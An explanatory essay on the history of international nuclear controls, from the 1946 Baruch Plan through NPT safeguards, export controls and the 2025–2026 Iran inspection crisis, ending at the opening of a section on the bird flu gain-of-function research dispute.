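The plan allowed national and private power stations because the consultants believed that the Authority could "denature" their fuel by mixing the fissile material with another isotope, or variety, of the same element. The fuel would still produce heat, but nobody could make an effective bomb from it by any method then known. Makers of industrial alcohol similarly add chemicals that make it undrinkable but leave it useful as a solvent. If denaturing had worked perfectly, these power stations would have had only a by-product hazard.

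Isotopes of an element have the same chemical properties, so ordinary chemistry cannot undo the mixing. The public overestimated this protection. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the wartime bomb, called together twelve of its leading scientists to clarify the matter. Their statement appeared in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April. They wrote that in some cases denaturing would make a weapon much less effective but still possible. A country could also reverse the process. Building the necessary plant and treating enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but a country that already had the plant might need only months.

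Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas of Monsanto signed both this statement and the original report, which had already warned that denaturing could be reversed. They still expected denaturing to help as part of a wider system.

Denaturing has turned out to be more useful for uranium than for plutonium. Low-enriched uranium is in effect denatured, because uranium-238 dilutes the uranium-235, and most of the world's power reactors run on it. But a country with its own enrichment plant can reverse the dilution. Acton reports that specialists disagree about whether the plutonium in spent fuel from modern power reactors is suitable for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats almost all plutonium as usable. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the early proposals, says that denaturing is not technically possible, which is too strong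 for uranium.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States in the talks. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan before he presented it on 14 June 1946.

Barnard and colleagues had concentrated on giving other countries enough warning to respond. Baruch's most conspicuous change was to call for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of offences that ranged from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority's work (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He wanted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their right to veto its decisions in such cases. He argued that there would be no time for long discussion, since a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year.

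Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and others thought the veto was largely irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could go to war without the Security Council's approval, and if they were unwilling to fight, a vote would not help much. Baruch nevertheless made the veto a central issue and later found it hard to compromise.

The order of events mattered more. The Authority would begin with the world's uranium, including a survey of Soviet deposits. The United States would release its secrets in stages, and would stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones only when the whole system was working. Before Baruch, the consultants had also started with raw materials and left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

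On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse. Countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, a UN committee would oversee compliance, and the veto would remain. The table compares what would have happened if either agreement had collapsed early.

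| Plan | First major step | Position if the agreement then collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch | Survey of uranium deposits | The United States still has its bombs and knows where the Soviet uranium is |
| Gromyko | Destruction of all bombs | The United States has no bombs and knows little more about the Soviet programme |

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, recognised the Soviet Union's difficulty with the plan. He compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. In his view, the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

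On 31 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved little because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and no system of control could work without Soviet participation. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history of the Manhattan Project, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948.

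### Why the talks failed

Oppenheimer blamed the Soviet government for much of the failure, but he also criticised the American approach. He called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and thought that Washington should have dealt directly with the Soviet leaders. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, cites Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Summerscales adds that Soviet officials had been cautiously interested in the consultants' version. But that version also let the United States keep its bombs for an unspecified time, so milder language about punishment would probably not have been enough to win Soviet agreement.

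Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever terms the plan offered. He committed the Soviet Union fully to building one after August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection indicate that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

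American leaders had their own reasons to hold back. They were bringing troops home from Europe and relied on the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army. Many also expected their lead to last. Groves believed that the Soviet Union had only poor uranium ore and lacked the technology to exploit it quickly. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had given up hope of agreement by mid-1946, and both sides kept negotiating largely for propaganda.

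These explanations are difficult to separate because each government's behaviour gave the other a reason for its own. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American weapons either. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes to prevent an agreement.

Inspection was the obstacle that better diplomacy could have done least to remove. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed which Soviet sites to bomb, an extreme case of the risk that Vaynman and Volpe describe. The Soviets had reason to fear such an attack, because during the American nuclear monopoly several US generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

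The incentives were also very different from those of the Montreal Protocol, whose members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The Soviet Union could expect to gain a bomb by staying out of the 1946 plan, and nobody could impose a comparable penalty on it short of war.

### Secrecy and the Soviet bomb

While the talks were under way, Congress chose to keep nuclear information secret. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put a civilian commission in charge of nuclear energy and gave the government ownership of fissile material. It also created a category of information called "restricted data", which covered the manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material and its use to generate power. On the usual reading of the law, such information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory, unless the government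 releases it. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

The Act also prohibited sharing information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. This cut off Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

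Much of the information was no longer secret. On 12 August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Groves supported publication to justify the project's cost and define what its scientists could discuss. He thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team and a Soviet spy, had passed on more valuable information.

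The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, surprising most American intelligence analysts. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Nobody can say how long the Soviet programme would have taken without spies, but Acheson's committee had thought that disclosing enough information to negotiate an agreement might shorten a capable country's five-year programme by as much as a year. Secrecy could delay such a country, but once its scientists knew that a bomb was possible, they could work out much of the rest themselves.

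### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower offered the United Nations a different bargain, which became known as Atoms for Peace. The United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. An international agency would help distribute nuclear material and check that it stayed in peaceful use. Congress loosened the secrecy rules in 1954 to allow this, and the agency, the IAEA, was founded in 1957.

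The IAEA was much weaker than the Authority proposed in 1946. Countries kept their own mines, reactors and enrichment plants, and the agency inspected some of the work done there. Governments had returned to a form of the approach that Barnard and colleagues had considered hopeless, partly because countries would accept it.

Summerscales charges that Atoms for Peace had the opposite of its intended effect, since France, India and Pakistan received peaceful nuclear help and later built weapons. India is the clearest example. Canada supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test, and the United States supplied the heavy water, which some reactors need to run. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it described the test as a "peaceful" explosion. The other two cases are weaker. France had founded its atomic energy agency in 1945, eight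 years before Eisenhower's speech. Pakistan's first bombs used uranium enriched with technology that one of its engineers had taken from Europe, although American training and a research reactor had helped the country build expertise.

The reply is that countries had little reason to admit inspectors without something in return. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian quoted by Summerscales, describes the release of civilian knowledge as a major "carrot" for joining an international agreement. On this view, some countries would have developed reactors even without the offer, and with no inspectors present. This is plausible for the industrial countries of western Europe, but less so for poorer countries, which would have waited much longer for a reactor. The United States also began exporting research reactors before the IAEA existed to inspect them, so at first it had to rely on buyers' promises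 and on inspection rights it negotiated with each of them.

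## Nuclear fission: safeguards and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only four had them then, and China became the fifth in 1964. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, replaced the separate promises that reactor buyers had made under Atoms for Peace with a common set of rules for most of the world.

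### The bargain

The treaty divides its members into two classes. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep their weapons. These are the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

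Article IV affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy but does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Iran and many developing countries think the right covers both, and the United States has denied that it does, but the treaty bans neither. A member can therefore lawfully build the kind of plant that the 1946 planners wanted only an international agency to run. Article X also lets a member leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government could build, under inspection, the plants it needs to make material for a bomb and then withdraw.

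The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That figure includes North Korea, whose withdrawal the other parties have never formally settled. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

### How safeguards work

A country first declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. It must also describe the design of each nuclear plant, starting when it decides to build the plant, so that inspectors can work out where to take measurements and how material might leave. The full procedures apply once uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel, so they do not cover mines.

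The operator then keeps accounts for each part of the plant. Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 280 kg. It should have 520 kg. If the operator measures 517 kg, the missing 3 kg is "material unaccounted for". The cause may be measurement error, dust stuck in a pipe or theft.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows inspectors whether someone has opened a container, though it can't prevent them from doing so. If the seal is intact and the cameras recorded nothing unusual, inspectors can still rely on last year's measurement. They call this continuity of knowledge, and if they lose it, they have to measure the material again.

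Inspectors compare a plant's accounts with the material on site. They count fuel assemblies, weigh cylinders and send samples to laboratories. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, because a few stray particles can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than its owner declared. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists some of the tricks they look for, including dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant until the inspectors leave.

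If the country cannot explain a discrepancy, the IAEA's Director General reports it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find the country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions. The IAEA can do little more than withdraw its assistance. The five countries that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons are also the five that can veto sanctions in the Council, so Baruch's complaint about the veto still applies.

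The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It also estimates how long a well-prepared country would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the agency's goals for how quickly inspectors should notice a loss.

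| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the International Atomic Energy Agency's goal for detecting a loss allows more time than conversion takes, so a country that had prepared everything else could finish a weapon's metal parts before a monthly check revealed the loss. The agency may also relax its detection goals in countries where it has concluded, under the stricter rules it adopted in 1997, that all nuclear material is in peaceful use.

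### The limits of accounting

Accounting works well for things inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies. It is much harder in plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or a powder. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, revisits a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about the reprocessing plant Japan was then planning at Rokkasho.

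The plant was designed for about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year. One significant quantity, 8 kg, is about 0.1% of that. The accepted measurement error for such plants was about 1%, or 75 kg, so a loss of nine significant quantities could fall within it.

Inspectors need a margin beyond that. They want a 95% chance of noticing a real loss and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. If errors follow the usual bell curve, the alarm has to be set 1.645 standard errors above zero to keep false alarms down to 5%. The real loss has to be another 1.645 above the alarm level to set it off 95% of the time. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore:

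3.29 × 0.01 × 7,500 kg ≈ 247 kg

That is about 31 significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg, the plant would have to reduce its measurement error to about 0.03%, roughly a thirtieth of the accepted figure. Taking inventory every month instead of every year would lower the smallest detectable loss in each period to about 21 kg, but that is still more than two significant quantities, and the operator would have to keep interrupting work to take the inventories.

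Similar problems have occurred in practice. By 1994 a Japanese fuel factory at Tokai could not account for 69 kg of plutonium, apparently because powder had stuck to the equipment. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing the equipment, and reduced the figure to less than 10 kg. In 2003 Japan admitted that a reprocessing plant on the same site had accumulated a shortfall of 206 kg since 1977. A few months later it attributed most of this to waste and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained.

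The most informative case is a leak at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, because the loss was real. A broken pipe spilled liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium onto the floor of a sealed room. The plant's accountants noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, before its safety instruments gave any clear warning but about eight months after the leak began. The goal was to detect a loss of about 8 kg within a month.

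Nobody has shown that anyone stole plutonium from these plants, but the material accounts alone could not rule it out, so the IAEA also depends on cameras, seals and its knowledge of the building. A thief would have to defeat those safeguards too, so the calculation overstates the chance of stealing 8 kg undetected. It also suggests that the safest choice is not to build large reprocessing plants.

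### Why low enrichment is most of the work

The main difficulty with uranium is that a legal product is already close to an illegal one. An enrichment plant removes uranium-238, and *The Uranium Enrichment Process* (Katz, 2023) counts the atoms that must be removed at each stage. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (Holdren) calculates the share of the total work done by the time uranium reaches 5% and 60% enrichment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, provides the figure for 20%.

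| Uranium-235 share | Uranium-238 atoms removed in this step | Uranium-238 atoms left for every 7 of uranium-235 | Share of the work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | – | 993 | 0% |
| 5% (power reactors) | 860 | 133 | 71% |
| 20% (some research reactors) | 105 | 28 | about 90% |
| About 60% | 23 | 5 | 97% |
| About 90% (weapons grade) | 4 | 1 | 100% |

Most of the work of enriching uranium is removing the huge amount of uranium-238 at the start. Once the uranium is enriched enough for a power station, there is much less material left to process, and enriching it further takes far fewer machines. A country that has enriched fuel for its reactors, openly and under inspection, has therefore done more than two-thirds of the work of making weapons-grade uranium.

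Reprocessing also shortens the time needed to turn plutonium into weapon components. The plutonium in used fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive waste, and the IAEA estimates that converting it would take one to three months. Once a plant has separated the plutonium, the estimate falls to one to three weeks.

Because of these shortcuts, diplomats argue much more about enrichment and reprocessing than about reactors. A country that has a power station but neither kind of plant has no quick route to a bomb, and it gives up very little electricity because it can buy fuel. The United Arab Emirates promised to do without both in a 2009 agreement with the United States, and has since built four large reactors. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose supplier cuts them off for political reasons.

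A country that trusts its foreign suppliers of enriched uranium loses little by giving up enrichment. A country that doesn't trust them would still have to depend on a few of them, and Russia alone has over 40% of the world's enrichment capacity. Governments that want to keep the option of building a bomb can also cite this dependence as their reason to enrich, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is real.

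### Changing the fuel in research reactors

Engineers found something close to a safer design for one group of reactors. Many of the research reactors that the United States and the Soviet Union exported ran on uranium enriched to 80% or more, because a small core packed with uranium-235 produces an intense supply of neutrons for experiments. The fresh fuel could be used in weapons, and universities often kept it under light guard.

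In 1978 the United States began developing replacement fuel with less than 20% uranium-235. The core still needs about as much uranium-235 as before, so if the share falls from 93% to 19.75%, each fuel plate has to hold 4.7 times as much uranium (93 ÷ 19.75). In practice it needs slightly more, because uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. The plates could not get much bigger, so the engineers developed denser uranium compounds. American regulators approved the most successful, a uranium silicide, in 1988.

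Most reactors that switched from highly enriched fuel lost only a small part of their neutron supply. More than 100 research reactors and plants making medical isotopes have converted or closed. By the test used here, highly enriched fuel was a by-product hazard for the facilities that converted, although nobody could have been sure of that before the new fuel existed.

The separation is only partial. A few reactors, including some of the best in the United States and one near Munich, have such compact cores that silicide fuel is not dense enough. Engineers have worked on a denser uranium-molybdenum fuel for decades. American and British submarines also run on highly enriched uranium. The treaty does not forbid this use, and a member without nuclear weapons may take material out of ordinary safeguards for a submarine reactor if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA.

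Enriching uranium to just under 20% also takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Conversion is therefore a good defence against thieves and governments without an enrichment plant, but a much weaker one against governments that have one.

### India and the suppliers' cartel

India had never joined the NPT, and the Canadian-supplied reactor that made the plutonium for its 1974 test was not under IAEA safeguards, so the test exposed a gap in the rules for exporters. A committee of treaty members had been working since 1971 on a list of goods that exporters should sell only under safeguards, but France, a major supplier, was outside the treaty.

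Seven supplier countries, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their guidelines through the IAEA in 1978. The guidelines ask exporters to require safeguards and physical protection for nuclear goods, to control resale, and to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. A second part, added in 1992, covers dual-use goods such as high-strength metals and precision machine tools.

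The Nuclear Suppliers Group treats suppliers as a chokepoint, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFC producers. But its rules are voluntary, and each of its 48 current members enforces them through its own export laws. Pakistan got around the early rules by buying parts one at a time from European companies. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer who led its enrichment programme, later sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

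Commercial and diplomatic interests have weakened the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear material. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, they exempted India, whose 1974 nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

### Iraq and the search for undeclared plants

Iraq belonged to the treaty, and inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites regularly. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that it had also run a large secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at a complex they already inspected. Iraq had used electromagnetic separators, a Manhattan Project method that most specialists thought obsolete, and the 1946 consultants had feared this kind of surprise.

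In 1990 Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded research reactor fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted the work. This episode is one of the clearest arguments for converting such reactors to low-enriched uranium.

Until then the IAEA had mostly checked whether a country's declarations were correct. After Iraq it also tried to check whether they were complete. In 1993 it began reviewing its methods and separated the measures it could already take from those that needed new legal powers. The second group became the Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries sign in addition to their ordinary safeguards agreements.

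Under the Additional Protocol, a country also reports on uranium mines, research related to nuclear fuel and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. About 140 countries have brought it into force. But it is voluntary, and Iran has applied it only for a few years at a time. Lyman notes that the IAEA's own head of safeguards conceded that the extra powers could not guarantee finding every secret plant.

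### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and let IAEA inspectors in in 1992. Their samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The IAEA asked to see two waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

During talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its decision to leave the treaty, and under a 1994 agreement it froze its plutonium production for eight years. The agreement broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

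Inspectors noticed North Korea's false declaration within months, but the response to it failed. China was unwilling to support sanctions harsh enough to threaten North Korea's government, and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire.

This breach changed the rules least. In 2009 the Security Council declared that a country remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the treaty. It also encouraged exporters to demand the right to take back their equipment and material if a customer withdraws. Article X, which allows withdrawal, remains unchanged, and retrieving a reactor from an unwilling country would be difficult.

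### Iran

Iran has been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, which it had not declared to the IAEA. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran refused to stop enriching uranium.

A 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers suspended those sanctions. Iran accepted a 3.67% ceiling on enrichment and a low limit on its stockpile of enriched uranium. American officials estimated that it would then need about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, instead of two or three months. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year and started enriching uranium to 60% in 2021.

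On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for not cooperating with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran justified this partly by citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

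Iran's second war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. In June, after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, American officials announced that Iran would invite inspectors back, according to Agence France-Presse's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026). An Iranian spokesman denied that Iran had made any new commitment, according to *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026) by PressTV, from Iran's state broadcaster. By September, Iran and the United States were again attacking each other's forces and ships.

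On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), new sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the resolution, can veto them. Iran's ambassador argued that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Iran's president offered to accept verification as part of a wider agreement, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

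In its next report, on 13 November, the IAEA said it still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network targeted in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany maintained that no technical obstacle prevented visits to the other sites.

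The main worry is Iran's missing stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, which the IAEA estimated at 440.9 kg before the June 2025 strikes. About 265 kg of that is uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. For a year and a half, nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where the stockpile is.

The strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program because it lost its working enrichment plants, but the IAEA also lost track of material it had previously measured to the nearest tenth of a kilogram. Whether the delay was worth the lost information depends on how quickly Iran could rebuild, which is harder to judge without inspectors. Other governments may also conclude that admitting inspectors does not protect them from attack, although Iran had been enriching uranium well beyond any obvious civilian need.

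### The 2026 review conference

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. In 2015 the United States rejected a proposal for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it was occupying.

This time the main obstacle was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that American delegates insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that negotiators had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded sites. The conference president decided not to put the draft forward.

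The draft was already weak on disarmament. The five recognised nuclear powers had worked together to remove specific commitments from it, although the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, had expired that February. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) predicts that many other members will conclude that the five care only about stopping others from getting the bomb.

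A failed conference does not change anyone's legal obligations, and inspections elsewhere continue. The treaty does not need renewing, because members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The greater danger is that a government deciding whether to stay in the treaty will no longer think the other side is keeping its part of the bargain.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and the other nine still have theirs. Roughly thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and most of them have never built a weapon. North Korea is the only country that joined the treaty and went on to build a bomb.

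Kennedy was describing a possibility, and his figures may have been too high from the start. To estimate how much the controls contributed, political scientists have mostly compared countries over time. For each country and year, they record whether the country was pursuing a bomb, whether it had joined the treaty, what threats it faced and how much industry it had, then look for factors that predict a weapons programme. There are fewer than twenty serious programmes to study, so reclassifying one or two countries can change a result.

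Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), found that treaty members were less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes. But the treaty may not be the cause, since countries that don't want nuclear weapons have little reason to refuse to sign. Jo and Gartzke also concluded that the treaty had not limited proliferation worldwide.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used data from 1970 to 2000 and tried to account for each country's prior inclination to join the treaty. Membership was still associated with a lower chance of pursuing a bomb. This is some evidence that the treaty works, but a government's private intentions are difficult to estimate, and errors in those estimates would affect the conclusion.

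In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller credits the threat of sanctions with deterring new weapons programmes. He points out that American laws passed in the late 1970s made this threat much more credible. After that, countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection were much less likely to start a programme. Sanctions rarely stopped programmes already under way.

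Miller's explanation is that the threat of sanctions had already deterred the countries most vulnerable to them. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb and 15 give up the idea for fear of losing American trade. The other five trade little with the United States, so they start programmes and continue them under sanctions. Anyone who looks only at those five will conclude that sanctions never work, although the threat stopped the other 15.

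Alliances have a similar effect. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, 2014) combined a statistical comparison with a study of South Korea and found that countries under a nuclear power's protection were less likely to seek their own weapons. Protection also gives the protector leverage. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to abandon its weapons programme and indicated that the alliance was at stake. It is therefore difficult to tell how much of the effect comes from reassurance and how much from the threat of losing protection.

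Jacques Hymans thinks that outsiders get too much credit for the failure of nuclear weapons projects. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), he counts seven dedicated projects launched before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since then, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans blames bad management, arguing that most of the later projects were in countries whose rulers interfered with their scientists and harmed the work.

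However, those projects also faced export controls and inspections that the earlier ones had not, so the slowdown fits both explanations. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp used the history of centrifuge development to argue that small teams with ordinary engineering skills could build basic machines without much foreign help, which supports neither explanation very well. If he is right, many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, and their reasons matter more than the technical barriers.

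Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) challenges the idea of offering civilian technology in exchange for restraint. Fuhrmann assembled more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes later, especially if they faced military threats. He argues that the help trained scientists and supplied equipment, which made a bomb look cheaper and more achievable when a crisis came.

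Some governments probably sought civilian help because they already wanted a bomb, which would produce the same pattern. Fuhrmann argues that this cannot explain the whole effect. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. A power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but it also attracts scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and gives a country more to lose from sanctions.

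The two findings are compatible if the kind of help matters. Fuhrmann counted agreements on research and training as well as power stations. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that help with the most sensitive technology, including enrichment and reprocessing, made a country more likely to acquire weapons. That fits with how much of the work of making a bomb is done in enrichment and reprocessing plants, and it suggests that suppliers can sell power reactors fairly safely if they don't share the technology for those plants.

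The treaty probably achieved more in combination with these other pressures than the separate studies indicate. A secret enrichment plant is a breach only because a country has promised to declare it, and a recognised breach makes it easier to organise sanctions. Force also played a part. Iraq's programme ended after a war, and an Israeli air strike destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 under heavy pressure after years of sanctions. All three tried to build a bomb despite being treaty members, but none of them finished one.

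## Gain-of-function research: the bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In late 2011 two research groups were about to publish papers on how a deadly bird flu virus might start spreading between people. An American advisory board asked them to leave out the details, which started a dispute that lasted more than a year. Members of the board compared the situation to 1974, when biologists paused some of their own experiments until they could agree on safety rules.

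### The recombinant DNA precedent

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. One group combined DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours, with DNA that could copy itself inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some scientists feared that bacteria carrying this DNA might escape and spread cancer. The researchers stopped, and in 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a voluntary pause on some kinds of recombinant DNA work.

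In February 1975 about 150 biologists, doctors, lawyers and journalists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. The National Academies' workshop summary *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reports that the scientists felt strongly that other people would decide for them if they could not agree. They voted almost unanimously to resume the work with precautions that depended on the risk. These included physical precautions, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

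The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules along these lines in 1976. They required local committees to review experiments, and a national committee advised NIH on the whole system. The rules bound only institutions that received NIH money.

Between 1977 and 1982 NIH exempted most experiments from the rules, after researchers had investigated the feared hazards and found no evidence of harm. Relaxing the rules was fairly easy because the danger, even if real, would have been mostly a by-product of the work, and scientists could test for it. Nobody wanted bacteria that could spread cancer, so using weakened strains made the work safer without defeating its purpose.

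In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing these rules, which it had revised many times. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy covering all laboratory research on biohazards, including unmodified natural pathogens. Institutions that receive any NIH funding would have to apply it to all such research, whoever funds it. NIH's comparison of the current and proposed rules (2026) indicates that oversight would become lighter for low-risk work, some of which a single committee member could approve. Institutions would also have to publish reports of all their laboratory incidents online. At present, people can use freedom of information requests to obtain the reports sent to NIH.

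### Could bird flu spread between people?

H5N1 is a bird flu virus first found in people in 1997. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, of which 340 (59%) were fatal. Most patients had caught the virus from birds, and it hardly ever passed between people.

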